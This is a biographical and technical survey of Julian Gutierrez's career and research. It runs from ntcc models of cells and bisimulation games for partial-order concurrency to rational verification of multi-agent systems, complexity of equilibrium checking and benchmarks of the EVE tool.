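# Julian Gutierrez: career and research on concurrency, games and the verification of multi-agent systems

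## Career, posts and funding, and the basic ideas behind the work

Julian Gutierrez is a computer scientist who works on logic, games and concurrency, the study of systems whose parts run at the same time. He is Senior Lecturer in Computer Science and AI at the University of Sussex, and earlier held posts at Cambridge, Oxford and Monash University in Australia. Most of his research is about how to work out what a system with many interacting parts will do from a mathematical description of it. Running the system gives only a small part of the answer, because the parts can usually interact in far more ways than anyone could test.

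He uses logic to describe a system's behaviour and games to help decide whether that behaviour occurs. In his early work, a game is mainly a proof technique in which two imaginary players dispute whether a system has some property. From 2013 onwards, the players are more often the parts of the system, each with its own goal.

### Cali and Edinburgh

Gutierrez's earliest papers come from AVISPA, a research group at Pontificia Universidad Javeriana in Cali, Colombia. In November 2006 he and two colleagues there, Alejandro Arbeláez and Jorge Pérez, argued for describing living cells in a language designed for concurrent programs. Their paper, *Timed Concurrent Constraint Programming in Systems Biology*, uses ntcc, a small abstract language in which processes communicate through a shared store of constraints. A constraint is a partial statement about a quantity, for example that it lies below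 some bound. A process can add a constraint to the store, or wait until the store implies a constraint it needs. Time in ntcc advances in discrete steps.

The language ntcc was attractive for biology because it can model a system without complete information about it. Biologists often know only a range for a quantity, and a constraint can express a range. They may also not know how fast two reactions run relative to each other, and ntcc has an operator that starts a process after a finite delay of unknown length. The group used ntcc to model the sodium-potassium pump, which uses an animal cell's energy to exchange sodium ions inside the cell for potassium ions outside it. It also modelled networks of genes that regulate one another, including mutations in such a network, and built a simulator called ntccSim.

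The plan was to prove properties of processes as well as simulate them, using the logic that comes with ntcc. If a process P guarantees a property A, then a process that launches P at every time step guarantees "always A", and one that launches P after an unknown delay guarantees "eventually A". A simulation has to use particular delays, whereas the proof covers all of them, and Arbeláez and colleagues gave this as their reason for wanting both. Gutierrez, Pérez and colleagues (2007) described the work as a first approach in *Timed concurrent constraint programming for analysing biological systems*. Gutierrez later moved away from biology but has continued to publish on concurrency and temporal logic.

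He received his doctorate in 2011 from the University of Edinburgh, where he worked in the Laboratory for Foundations of Computer Science. His thesis, Gutierrez (2011), *On Bisimulation and Model-Checking for Concurrent Systems with Partial Order Semantics*, is about logics and games for concurrent systems. Julian Bradfield was his main supervisor and Ian Stark his co-supervisor; Richard Mayr and Mogens Nielsen examined him. He probably started around 2007 or 2008, since he thanks Bradfield for three years of guidance. He also thanks Camilo Rueda, who co-wrote the 2007 ntcc paper, among others, for backing his application.

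An Overseas Research Studentship and a PhD scholarship from Edinburgh's School of Informatics funded Gutierrez's doctorate. While finishing it, he also worked part-time as a research assistant on "Solving Parity Games and Mu-Calculi", grant EP/G012962/1 from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder. During his doctorate he visited Glynn Winskel in Cambridge and Luke Ong in Oxford to discuss parts of the thesis, and he later worked at both universities.

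### Cambridge, Oxford and Monash

By 2012 Gutierrez was a postdoctoral researcher at the Cambridge Computer Laboratory. He listed the laboratory as his address in *The Winning Ways of Concurrent Games* (2012), with Clairambault and Winskel, and again that October in *The μ-Calculus Alternation Hierarchy Collapses over Structures with Restricted Connectivity* (2012), with Klaedtke and Lange.

The European Research Council (ERC) probably funded the post, though the evidence is indirect. In February 2011 Markus Kuhn (2011) announced on the Cambridge department's website that Winskel had won an ERC Advanced Grant of 2.4 million euros over five years for a project on "Events, Causality and Symmetry". Clairambault and Winskel acknowledge the grant, under the short name ECSYM, in a paper of their own on games. Gutierrez worked with both men on closely related games while the grant ran, but his name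 appears in neither the announcement nor that acknowledgement.

He moved to Oxford between late 2012 and the publication in 2013 of Gutierrez and Winskel's *Borel Determinacy of Concurrent Games*, which lists his address as Oxford's Computer Science Department. He was first a postdoctoral researcher there and then a lecturer. On a homepage titled *Julian Gutierrez*, he describes himself as an "Oxford University Lecturer", and *Dr Julian Gutierrez*, a University of Oxford page for people seeking an expert, gives his exact title as Departmental Lecturer in Computer Science. Neither page is dated, so the year of his promotion is unknown.

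At Oxford he began working with Michael Wooldridge, a specialist in multi-agent systems, on predicting what self-interested agents will do, and they continued to work together after his post there ended. Wooldridge is a co-author of roughly three in four of the about sixty dated publications in the University of Sussex's *Julian Gutierrez*. That list begins with the ntcc paper of 2007, and their joint publications in it run from 2013 to 2024. They also supervised doctoral students together, including Muhammad Najib, who thanks them both in his thesis, Najib (2019), *Rational Verification in Multi-Agent Systems*, and has remained a regular co-author. Oxford lists Lewis Hammond and Thomas Steeples as two more of Gutierrez's past students.

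A second ERC grant, number 291528 (RACE), supported Gutierrez's work at Oxford. He acknowledges it jointly with Wooldridge, Paul Harrenstein and Giuseppe Perelli in a survey of the field, Abate, Gutierrez and colleagues (2021), *Rational verification*. He had left Oxford by the time the survey appeared, but all three were his co-authors while he was there, so it is reasonable to link the grant to that period.

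The earliest firm date for Gutierrez at Monash is 30 June 2021, when the journal accepted the same survey. It gives his address as Monash's Faculty of Information Technology. He may have arrived some months earlier. Oxford continued to list him as an Associate Member.

A dated record names Gutierrez as a partner on one grant from his Monash years. In January 2022 Najib, then a postdoctoral researcher in Kaiserslautern, reported that the German Academic Exchange Service had funded "Optimal Decision-Making in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Learning Environment" through a scheme for joint Australian and German research. Najib and Anthony Lin took part from Germany, and Gutierrez and Frits de Nijs took part from Monash. Gutierrez is also an author on a Monash drone project funded by a US defence research programme, but nothing shows that he was an investigator on that award.

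### The present post at Sussex

The University of Sussex's *People and contacts*, in a copy saved on 27 March 2026, lists Gutierrez as Senior Lecturer in Computer Science and AI. A copy of the Sussex list from May 2024 already includes his name. The University of Oxford's *Julian Gutierrez* still describes him as a lecturer at Monash, but the page is undated and appears not to have been updated.

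Two documents from later in 2024 also connect Gutierrez with Monash. *NEUSIS* (Cai, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2024), the drone paper, dates from September, and one footnote in it places all seventeen authors at Monash. Because that footnote covers everyone at once, it is better evidence of where the project ran than of where each author was employed that month. Najib's slides for an August summer school, *Game-Theoretic Verification of Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), credit Gutierrez and give a Monash email address for him, but Najib was adapting older slides and may have kept the address from them.

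In his news entries, Najib records a visit to Gutierrez at Monash from January to 9 February 2024. Together with the Sussex list of May 2024, this suggests that Gutierrez moved from Monash to Sussex between February and May of that year. Neither university publishes the day he left or started, so the date is an inference and the two posts may have overlapped. The Sussex post itself is well documented, but no Sussex grant naming Gutierrez as an investigator has been found.

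### Five basic ideas

A small example illustrates the ideas that recur throughout this research. Two delivery robots, A and B, stand at opposite ends of a bridge wide enough for one. In each round, every robot that has not yet crossed either goes or waits. A robot that goes alone reaches the far side in that round. If both go in the same round, they meet in the middle and get stuck there permanently.

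The two robots form a **concurrent system**, a system whose parts can act independently and at the same time. Robot A can move without permission from B, and the set-up does not fix which robot goes first, so the behaviour of the whole system depends on how their moves combine. Gutierrez observes in his thesis that the rival mathematical models of ordinary step-by-step computation all compute the same functions from inputs to outputs. Theorists have no such agreement on what counts as the behaviour of a concurrent system. Many concurrent systems, such as operating systems, are also meant to run indefinitely, so researchers describe them by their infinite runs rather than by a final result.

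**Model checking** means deciding by algorithm whether a model of a system satisfies a property written in logic. A model of the bridge needs only five states: both robots waiting, only A across, only B across, both across, and jammed. Arrows show which moves lead from one state to another. To check whether the robots always avoid a jam, a model checker would search this diagram, report that the property fails, and typically return a counterexample, such as the run in which both robots go in the first round.

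The checker tests whether every run that the system P can produce satisfies the formula φ, which Abate and colleagues write as ⟦P⟧ ⊆ ⟦φ⟧. For the logic that Gutierrez uses most, the time this takes grows linearly with the size of the model but exponentially with the length of the formula, so short formulas can feasibly be checked even on fairly large models.

That logic is **linear temporal logic**, or LTL, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 as a language for specifying how programs behave over time. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic: X for "in the next state", F for "eventually", G for "always" and U for "until". If *a* means "A is across", *b* means "B is across" and *jam* means the blocked state, then G ¬*jam* means that the robots never jam, and F *a* means that A eventually gets across. The formula (¬*b*) U *a* means that A eventually gets across and B is not across before then.

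A **strategy** is a rule that specifies a player's move after every possible history of play. Robot A might follow the rule "go in every round until across", and robot B the rule "wait until A is across, then go". Together these rules determine a single infinite run, in which A crosses in the first round, B crosses in the second, and nothing changes after that. The robots choose simultaneously, so a strategy can depend on the other robot's earlier moves but not its current one.

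A **Nash equilibrium** is a choice of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Suppose A's goal is F *a* and B's goal is F *b*, so each robot only has to get across eventually. The two strategies just described form an equilibrium because both robots achieve their goals and so have nothing to gain by changing strategy.

With these goals, no equilibrium can end in a jam. If both robots were due to go in the same round, A could achieve its goal by letting B pass and crossing in the next round. A robot also cannot wait for ever in equilibrium. If both wait for ever, either one could cross at once, and if one has already crossed, the other could cross the empty bridge. The formula G ¬*jam* therefore holds in every run that comes from an equilibrium, although it fails when a model checker checks every possible run.

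The jam becomes the outcome of a Nash equilibrium if each robot instead aims to be across before the other, so that A's goal is (¬*b*) U *a* and B's is (¬*a*) U *b*. Suppose both follow the rule "go in every round until across". They jam in the first round and both fail. If A alone switches to waiting, B crosses first and A still fails, and the same holds for B with the roles swapped. Neither robot can therefore do better by changing only its own strategy.

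## Edinburgh and Cambridge: logics and games for concurrent systems

The two robots on the bridge moved in rounds, so every history of play was a simple sequence. But many concurrent systems have no common clock, so anyone describing one has to decide what it means for two actions to happen independently. Gutierrez's 2011 thesis is about how that decision affects checking the system.

System P runs two actions, *a* and *b*, in parallel (written *a* ‖ *b*). They might be writes to two separate files. System Q runs the same actions one at a time, in either order. **Interleaving semantics** describes a system by the orders in which its actions can occur, so P and Q are equivalent under it, because both allow *ab* and *ba*. **Partial order semantics** instead records which actions are independent, so *a* and *b* are unordered in P but ordered in each run of Q.

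The number of possible orders grows very fast with the number of independent actions. Ten such actions can occur in more than 3.6 million orders, and a tool that works with orders may run out of time or memory. Gutierrez gives this as one practical reason to keep the information about independence. Another is that some properties, such as "these two writes can never happen in parallel", are about independence itself. But keeping it makes some questions that have workable algorithms in the interleaving setting much harder, or leaves them with no algorithm at all.

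His main model is the **transition system with independence**, due to Mogens Nielsen and Glynn Winskel. It is a diagram of states joined by labelled arrows, called transitions, with a list of which pairs of transitions are independent. P has four states in a diamond: the start, after *a*, after *b*, and after both. Q can have the same diagram but no independent pairs. Independent transitions must be possible in either order and lead to the same state. The two *a* arrows on opposite sides of P's diamond also count as one action, so whatever is independent of one is independent of the other.

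The results also cover Petri nets and event structures, two other common models, because both translate into this model. In a Petri net, actions consume and produce tokens. An event structure is a set of events with a causal order and a list of which events exclude each other.

### Three kinds of bisimulation

Bisimulation is a notion of two systems behaving alike, and the thesis defines each kind of bisimulation by a game. Adam, the Falsifier, tries to show that the systems differ, and Eve, the Verifier, tries to show that they match. In each round Adam makes a transition in either system, and Eve answers with one in the other. A player who cannot move loses, and Eve wins if play goes on forever.

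For **strong bisimulation**, Eve's transition only has to carry the same label as Adam's. If Adam plays *a* in P, Eve plays *a* in Q. If he then plays *b*, she does too, and he has no move left. Eve wins whichever way Adam starts, so P and Q are strongly bisimilar, although only P has parallelism.

**History-preserving bisimulation** also requires that, after each round, the events in the two runs so far depend on one another in the same way. Adam now wins by playing *a* and then *b* in P, where his *b* does not depend on his *a*. Eve can copy the labels in Q, but her *b* depends on her *a*.

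In **hereditary history-preserving bisimulation**, Adam may also undo an earlier transition if it is independent of all later transitions. Eve must then undo her matching transition. An example from the thesis shows why this matters. Systems M and N each start with a choice between two copies of *a* ‖ *b*. In M, the first copy also allows *c* after *a* in place of *b*, and the second allows *d* after *b* in place of *a*. In N, the first copy allows both and the second allows neither.

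Eve can always find a history-preserving answer by choosing the right copy, but she loses once Adam can undo moves. He plays *a* in N's first copy, and she has to answer in M's first copy because he could play *c* next. He plays *b* and she follows. He then takes back *a* and plays *d*, which she cannot answer because her copy of M has no *d*.

For finite systems, an algorithm can decide strong bisimilarity in polynomial time and history-preserving bisimilarity in exponential time. Hereditary history-preserving bisimilarity is undecidable even for finite systems. In much of the thesis, Gutierrez looks for equivalences that capture more than history-preserving bisimilarity but are still decidable.

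### Logics that can express independence

Matthew Hennessy and Robin Milner had already shown that, if each state has finitely many transitions, two systems are strongly bisimilar exactly when they satisfy the same formulas of a simple logic. In this logic, ⟨*a*⟩φ means that the system can do an action *a* and reach a state where φ holds, and [*a*]φ means that φ holds after every possible *a*.

A **mu-calculus** extends a logic of this kind with two fixpoint operators. Roughly, μ expresses what must happen after finitely many steps, and ν what can continue for ever. The standard mu-calculus can express everything LTL can, and more. Bradfield had proved that, in general, deeper alternation of μ and ν keeps adding expressive power. Gutierrez, Klaedtke and Lange later showed that the resulting hierarchy collapses on certain structures with restricted connectivity. But no formula of the standard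 mu-calculus separates P from Q, however deeply its operators alternate, because the two are strongly bisimilar.

Gutierrez's new mu-calculi are based on two observations. Two transitions that leave the same state are either independent or in conflict. A transition that directly follows another either depends on it or is independent of it and just happened to come second. He therefore splits ⟨*b*⟩ into ⟨*b*⟩c, for a *b* that depends on the preceding transition, and ⟨*b*⟩nc, for a *b* that does not. The formula ⟨*a*⟩⟨*b*⟩nc true holds in P but not in Q.

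The **causal mu-calculus** combines these operators with the usual logical connectives and fixpoints. Gutierrez proved that two systems satisfy the same fixpoint-free formulas of this logic exactly when they are history-preserving bisimilar. The proof covers systems in which every state has finitely many transitions and two independent actions available at the same time never carry the same label. The systems must also be "free-choice" or have only "deterministic confusion".

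In a free-choice Petri net, actions that compete for a token need only that token, so events elsewhere cannot affect the choice between them. Confusion arises when two actions are independent and a third conflicts with both, or depends on one and conflicts with the other. Confusion is deterministic if all three actions have different labels, or if the third shares its label with the action it depends on. The class of systems with deterministic confusion includes a standard protocol that keeps two processes from entering a critical region together, which no free-choice net can represent.

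The theorem is surprising because the logic compares each transition only with the one just before it, while history-preserving bisimulation compares entire histories. History-preserving bisimilar systems always satisfy the same causal formulas, but the converse can fail outside the class. For example, suppose one system consists of two parallel processes that each repeat *a* forever, and another consists of three. After the first step, both systems always offer an *a* that depends on the last one and an *a* that does not, so no causal formula distinguishes them. They are not history-preserving bisimilar, however, because only the second can perform three mutually independent *a*'s at the start.

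Separation Fixpoint Logic, one of the new mu-calculi, can distinguish systems that differ only in their number of identical parallel processes. Its formula φ ∗ ψ means that the available independent transitions contain two separate groups, one satisfying φ and the other ψ. The formula ⟨*a*⟩true ∗ ⟨*a*⟩true ∗ ⟨*a*⟩true therefore holds for three processes that can each perform *a*, but not for two. The companion Trace Fixpoint Logic has an operator that restricts a formula to a largest possible set of mutually independent transitions. It cannot count identical processes, but it can express that two processes never write to the same critical region in parallel.

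### Games with sets of transitions

Eve and Adam can play a different game to decide whether a system satisfies a formula. Each position pairs a state with a part of the formula. Eve chooses at "or" and ⟨*a*⟩, where one true option makes that part true, and Adam chooses at "and" and [*a*], where one false option makes it false. If play never ends, Eve wins if the outermost fixpoint that recurs infinitely often is ν, and Adam wins if it is μ. Colin Stirling had designed this game for the standard mu-calculus, with players who choose one transition at a time.

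Gutierrez's version also lets the players choose sets of independent transitions. At φ ∗ ψ, Eve picks two separate groups, and Adam then decides which group and which formula to test. For ⟨*a*⟩true ∗ ⟨*b*⟩true in P, she offers {*a*} and {*b*} and wins either way. In Q no two transitions are independent, so she cannot form the groups, and she loses.

The same idea strengthens the history-preserving bisimulation game. Before moving, Adam may restrict play to a set of independent transitions, and Eve must answer with a matching set. In N he picks the *a* and *b* of the first copy. Every copy of M she can pick lacks either *c* or *d*, so he wins without undoing anything. On the restricted class of systems, these games give equivalences that lie strictly between the history-preserving and hereditary kinds and are decidable for finite systems.

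The thesis proves three properties of the games. For model checking, **soundness** means that Adam has a winning strategy whenever the formula is false, and **completeness** means that Eve has one whenever it is true. **Determinacy** means that one of them always has a winning strategy, which follows from the other two properties because a formula is either true or false of a given system. Determinacy holds for infinite systems too, but it does not by itself provide a way to find the winner.

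An algorithm can determine who wins the game when the system is finite. Such a system has finitely many states and sets of transitions, so the game has finitely many positions. The right move in a winning strategy depends only on the current position, so the algorithm can search through all strategies of this kind and recognise an endless play by its repetition. The number of sets can be exponential in the number of transitions, but Bradfield pointed out that the sets should be much smaller than the system in typical cases, where few actions are available in parallel.

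In *Model-checking games for fixpoint logics with partial order models*, Gutierrez and Bradfield (2010) also applied the method to "regular" infinite event structures, which have only finitely many different continuations, up to relabelling of events. The argument in the thesis uses a construction by P. S. Thiagarajan that turns such a structure back into a finite Petri net, on which the finite game can be played. Earlier work by Madhusudan had covered properties expressed in CTL*, a well-known branching-time logic. The new logic allows arbitrary fixpoints, but it allows sets to be chosen only from the transitions available at one state.

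### A game played on a partial order

In all these games, the players take turns at a single position. The thesis ends with a game in which they can act in several places at once. Gutierrez also published it in 2011 as *Concurrent Logic Games on Partial Orders*. The board is a partially ordered set, and play can split into independent branches that later join. In each round, Adam moves first and Eve responds on every branch where he has played. Branches then join once all those leading to the same joining point have reached it.

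Games of this kind can get stuck without a winner. In a counterexample from the thesis, Adam sends his branch towards one joining point and Eve sends hers towards another, but each point needs a second branch that never arrives. Gutierrez rules this out by requiring players to keep a join possible if it was possible before they moved. Under this rule, Eve has to follow both of her branches in the counterexample, and Adam wins.

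He also imposes a truth condition on the board. If the correct answer at a position favours Eve, every move by Adam must lead to another position that favours her, and Eve must have at least one move that does so. The same holds with the roles reversed. Under these conditions, and with suitable rules for who wins each play, the game is sound, complete and determined. Rock-paper-scissors fails the truth condition because every choice loses to some reply.

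One general proof then covers both bisimulation and model checking. There is again an algorithm for finite systems, because a technique by Kenneth McMillan produces a finite part of the board that contains every reachable state.

Gutierrez writes in his final chapter that he had not studied complexity in detail and expected his methods to be no faster in the worst case than the best ones for interleaving models. For lack of time, he had limited the new game to strong bisimulation, which ignores independence. He did not know whether hereditary bisimilarity becomes decidable on his restricted class, and he acknowledged that people find mu-calculus formulas hard to understand. Paolo Baldan and Silvia Crafa, partly inspired by his early results, had meanwhile designed a logic that also captures hereditary bisimilarity. The equivalence for their full logic is therefore undecidable, unlike those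 for his own logics.

### Event structures as games

In March 2011 Gutierrez presented his thesis results at the Cambridge Computer Laboratory, in a seminar called *Bisimulation and Model-Checking for Partial Order Models of Concurrency*. His later work there with Winskel and Pierre Clairambault builds on a general model of concurrent games, based on event structures, that Winskel and Silvain Rideau had recently proposed. In this model, each event is a move by Player or Opponent. Causality determines which moves must come before others, and conflict determines which moves exclude each other.

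Clairambault and colleagues added winning conditions to this model, which specify the sets of moves that count as a win for Player. They proved that if every play is finite and the game is race-free, then the game is determined, meaning that one of the players has a winning strategy. A game is race-free if, whenever both players have a move available at the same time, neither move can rule out the other. Determinacy matters for logic because a game that represents a formula should have a winner, and they used their games to give a meaning to the formulas of predicate calculus.

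A game with two moves shows what goes wrong otherwise. Player and Opponent can each take the only key, but only one of them can have it. Player wins by getting the key, and Opponent wins if Player doesn't get it. Neither has a winning strategy, because the other may take the key first. If there were a key for each of them, the two moves would be independent, like *a* and *b* in P, and Player would win by taking one.

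In 2013, Gutierrez and Winskel extended the theorem to infinite plays, proving that a concurrent game is determined if it is race-free and bounded-concurrent and its winning condition is a Borel set. Borel sets are built by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions, starting from conditions settled after finitely many moves. They include all goals written in LTL. Donald Martin had proved in 1975 that sequential games with Borel winning conditions are determined if both players can see all earlier moves. Gutierrez and Winskel's proof reduces concurrent games to games on trees, then reduces those to the classical games in which two players alternate forever.

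Bounded concurrency means that no move of one player is concurrent with infinitely many moves of the other. Suppose Opponent can press a button any number of times, even infinitely many, and Player can ring a bell once, independently of the presses. Player wins if the bell rings and Opponent presses the button infinitely many times, or if the bell never rings and Opponent presses it only finitely many times. This game is race-free because no move prevents another.

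If Player's strategy never rings the bell, Opponent wins by pressing for ever. If it does ring the bell, it can wait for only finitely many presses first, so Opponent wins by making those presses and then stopping. Opponent could beat every Player strategy by pressing until the bell rings and then stopping, but this model doesn't allow that. A strategy can make a move wait for an event, but it cannot cancel a move because an independent event has occurred. Opponent must therefore either press for ever regardless of the bell or stop at some point unless it rings. Player beats the first strategy by ringing the bell and the second by staying silent, so neither player has a winning strategy.

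Gutierrez and Winskel showed that both conditions are necessary: if either is dropped, some games have no winning strategy for any player. Unlike the truth condition in the thesis, these conditions concern only how the moves are arranged, so one can check them without knowing who should win. The two returned to the subject in a journal article, *On the determinacy of concurrent games on event structures* (2014).

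## Oxford: predicting what self-interested agents will do

In the concurrent games that Gutierrez studied at Cambridge, one side wins exactly when the other loses. At Oxford, he worked with Wooldridge, Harrenstein, Perelli and Najib on games with any number of players, in which several may succeed together or all may fail. The group wanted to predict what a system will do if each of its parts rationally pursues its own goal.

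Abate and colleagues illustrate the idea with eBay, where bidders often wait until just before the deadline to bid. An ordinary model checker treats this "sniping" as one of the many runs that the auction's rules allow. It becomes predictable once the model includes what the bidders want.

Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2020) also argue, in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*, that verifying AI systems has become a pressing problem because AI has spread into many areas of application. Abate, Gutierrez and colleagues make the same argument in their survey. Their examples of software agents include phone assistants, automated traders and navigation systems in self-driving cars. Such agents act for different people, whose aims may conflict. Gutierrez has no known interview, opinion piece or signed statement on AI risk.

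### Three questions about equilibria

Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Verification: From Model Checking to Equilibrium Checking*, set out the general approach. **Rational verification** means deciding which temporal properties a multi-agent system has when its agents play an equilibrium. It has three central questions:

- **Non-Emptiness:** does the system have a Nash equilibrium?
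- **E-Nash:** does at least one equilibrium produce a run that satisfies a given property?
- **A-Nash:** do all equilibria produce runs that satisfy it?

In *Iterated Boolean Games for Rational Verification* (2017), Gao, Gutierrez and Wooldridge trace these questions to work on a simple kind of game that Gutierrez, Harrenstein and Wooldridge introduced in *Iterated Boolean Games* (2013). Each player controls some true-or-false variables and has a goal written in LTL. In every round, all players set their variables simultaneously. A strategy is a deterministic machine with finite memory, and players in these games would gain nothing from infinite memory.

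Suppose player 1 sets *p* and player 2 sets *q*. Both want *p* and *q* to agree infinitely often, which is written GF(*p* ↔ *q*) in LTL. Some runs violate this goal, such as the one in which *p* is always true and *q* is always false, so ordinary model checking would report that the property can fail.

This property holds in every equilibrium, so the answer to A-Nash is yes. Suppose two strategies produce a run in which *p* and *q* agree only finitely often. Player 2's strategy is deterministic, so player 1 could switch to a strategy that works out player 2's next choice from the play so far and matches it. The variables would then agree in every round and player 1 would gain, so the original strategies were not an equilibrium.

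The players are in equilibrium if both always choose true, and also if both always choose false. The property GF *p*, meaning that *p* is true infinitely often, holds only in the first case. The answer to E-Nash is therefore yes and the answer to A-Nash is no.

Other games have no equilibrium. Suppose only the first round matters, and player 1 wants the variables to agree while player 2 wants them to differ. Whatever they choose, one player fails and could have succeeded by switching. The answer to A-Nash is then yes for every property, even an impossible one, because there is no equilibrium that could violate it. A yes to A-Nash therefore means little without also checking Non-Emptiness.

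Brice (2025), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, studies a similar problem, fixing one player's strategy and considering every rational response to it. When a fully rational response may not exist, he considers the responses that are as close to rational as possible.

### Whether agents will play an equilibrium

Agents may not play an equilibrium, even if each of them tries to. In the game with *p* and *q*, player 1 might expect the equilibrium in which both always choose true, while player 2 expects the one in which both always choose false. Each then plays its part of an equilibrium, but *p* and *q* always have different values. A yes answer to A-Nash means that a property holds in every equilibrium, but the property may still fail when agents combine strategies from different equilibria in this way.

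Gutierrez and colleagues reply that Nash equilibrium is a natural starting point. They do not argue it is the only relevant notion of rational behaviour, and they say a similar method could work for others. This is a reasonable defence of the research programme, but it does not show that real agents will reach an equilibrium.

Predicting behaviour this way is easier to justify when a designer supplies the agents' strategies. The group's software can compute a strategy for each agent, and if all the agents start with these, none can gain by changing its own. If a property has to hold whatever the agents do, ordinary model checking is still the right test.

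A system may also have many equilibria that behave differently. If the answer to A-Nash is yes, the property holds in all of them, so there is no need to predict which one will occur. If only some equilibria satisfy the property, as with GF *p*, A-Nash does not indicate which to expect. A designer can then supply the strategies of a good equilibrium or change the agents' incentives, which Gutierrez and his co-authors also studied.

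### The cost of an answer

If goals and properties can be any LTL formulas, all three questions are **2EXPTIME-complete**. This means an algorithm can answer them in doubly exponential time, roughly 2^(2^*n*) for an input of size *n*, and no algorithm can do fundamentally better in the worst case. The function 2^(2^*n*) is 256 when *n* is 3 and more than four billion when *n* is 5.

Most of the difficulty lies in finding the strategies. Checking whether given strategies form an equilibrium is PSPACE-complete, like LTL model checking, so the memory it needs grows only polynomially with the input. Abate and colleagues connect the harder questions with LTL synthesis, the problem of deciding whether one player can guarantee a formula φ whatever its opponent does. Pnueli and Rosner had proved it 2EXPTIME-complete.

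An algorithm for E-Nash would also solve LTL synthesis. Suppose the first player has the goal φ and the opponent has the goal ¬φ. If some equilibrium satisfies φ, the opponent fails and has no better strategy, so the first player's strategy guarantees φ. Conversely, a strategy that guarantees φ forms an equilibrium with any strategy of the opponent.

Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2019), in *On Computational Tractability for Rational Verification*, reduced the computation needed by restricting the formulas to GR(1), a fragment of LTL. These formulas express conditions such as "if clients send requests infinitely often, the server answers infinitely often". The goal GF(*p* ↔ *q*) is a simple case with no "if" part. The paper also covers **mean-payoff goals**, where each player wants to maximise its average reward per step over an infinite run. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022) returned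 to both GR(1) formulas and mean-payoff goals in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*.

The table shows the complexity of E-Nash for different combinations of goals and properties.

| Players' goals | Property to check | Complexity of E-Nash |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | Fixed-parameter tractable |
| Mean-payoff | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
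| Mean-payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete |

A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if the time needed to solve it grows only polynomially once a chosen feature of the input stays fixed. NP-complete problems have no known polynomial-time algorithm, but an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Both kinds of problem take far less time to solve than problems that require doubly exponential time.

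The restriction excludes some natural goals. These GR(1) formulas depend only on what happens infinitely often, so they cannot express a bridge robot's goal of crossing before the other robot unless the model's states record who crossed first.

### Equivalent systems with different equilibria

Model checkers often merge bisimilar states to shrink a system before checking it. The smaller system satisfies the same LTL properties as the original. But *Nash Equilibrium and Bisimulation Invariance* (Gutierrez, Harrenstein and colleagues, 2018) showed that one of the two systems can have a Nash equilibrium when the other has none.

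Their counterexample has three players. Player 1 wants *p* to hold at some point, player 2 wants *q* to hold at some point, and player 3 wants neither ever to hold. If players 1 and 2 both choose *a* in the first round, the game enters a final state in which player 3 has succeeded. If only player 1 switches to *b*, the game goes to state *s*, and if only player 2 switches, it goes to state *t*. In both *s* and *t*, player 3 can guarantee blocking either player 1 or player 2, but not both.

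Player 3 can therefore threaten to block player 1 in *s* and player 2 in *t*. Neither of them can gain by switching, so this is an equilibrium. But exactly the same things can happen from *s* as from *t*, so a tool may merge them. If strategies depend only on the sequence of states so far, which is the usual assumption, player 3 can no longer tell who switched. Whichever player it plans to block, the other can gain by switching. Every other combination of strategies also lets someone gain by switching, so the merged system has no equilibrium.

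Gutierrez and colleagues repaired this in three ways. In the first, strategies depend on the players' past actions, so player 3 sees who chose *b*, and both systems have an equilibrium. In the second, strategies depend only on which propositions have been true so far. In the third, they depend on states, but a player must act the same way after histories that are bisimilar at every step. Under either of the last two, player 3 must treat *s* and *t* alike even before they merge, so neither system has an equilibrium.

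Under each repair, bisimilar systems either all have an equilibrium or all lack one, but different repairs can lead to different results for the same system. Anyone using the method therefore has to decide what the agents can observe.

Two-player games with LTL goals do not need a repair, because a player with only one opponent always knows who has departed from the plan. The problem can still arise with two players if their goals depend on the actions themselves. It also persists under some stricter notions of equilibrium, so it is not peculiar to Nash equilibrium.

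### How EVE finds equilibria

The group's own software, the Equilibrium Verification Environment (EVE), uses strategies that depend on past actions. A user describes each agent by listing its variables, the rules for changing them and its LTL goal. EVE can answer all three questions and compute strategies for the agents.

EVE first translates each goal into an automaton that follows the run and gives each state a number. The goal holds exactly when the smallest number that appears infinitely often is even. For GF(*p* ↔ *q*), the number can be 0 when the variables agree and 1 when they differ.

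EVE then goes through each set of players who might fail to achieve their goals in an equilibrium. For each player in the set, it finds the states from which all the other players in the game could together stop that player from succeeding. It does this by solving a **parity game**, an infinite game between two sides on a graph with numbered positions, in which the smallest number seen infinitely often decides the winner. Here the single player is one side and everyone else is the other. The others choose first in each round, so the single player can respond to their choice.

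EVE next removes the states and moves that would let a failing player succeed despite the others' efforts to stop it. It then searches what is left for a run in which everyone else succeeds. Such a run always comes from an equilibrium, because the players who succeed have no reason to depart from it, and if a failing player departs, the others switch to stopping that player.

In the game with *p* and *q*, neither player can stop the other, because whichever player responds can always match the other. So EVE can find only equilibria in which both succeed. For E-Nash, it adds the property to the final search. For A-Nash, it searches for an equilibrium that violates the property and, if it finds one, returns the strategies as a counterexample.

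These equilibria rely on threats, and the players who carry out a threat may have to give up their own goals. Nash equilibrium allows such threats, but **subgame-perfect equilibrium** rules them out by requiring the strategies to remain an equilibrium after every possible history. Brice proved that deciding whether a game has such an equilibrium with each player's payoff in a given range is NP-complete for both parity and mean-payoff games, so requiring credible threats does not by itself make the problem undecidable.

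### Experiments with EVE

Gutierrez and colleagues compared EVE with two other tools, PRALINE and MCMAS. One test used a gossip protocol, in which servers holding copies of the same data alternate between serving clients and exchanging updates. Each server's goal is to exchange updates infinitely often. EVE confirmed that in every equilibrium at least one server also serves clients infinitely often. The table shows how many seconds each tool took to decide whether an equilibrium exists, with a limit of two hours.

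| Servers | States | EVE | PRALINE | MCMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 760.65 |
| 5 | 32 | 2.30 | 10.06 | Over limit |
| 6 | 64 | 16.63 | 255.02 | Over limit |
| 7 | 128 | 203.05 | 5,156.48 | Over limit |
| 8 | 256 | 4,697.49 | Over limit | Over limit |

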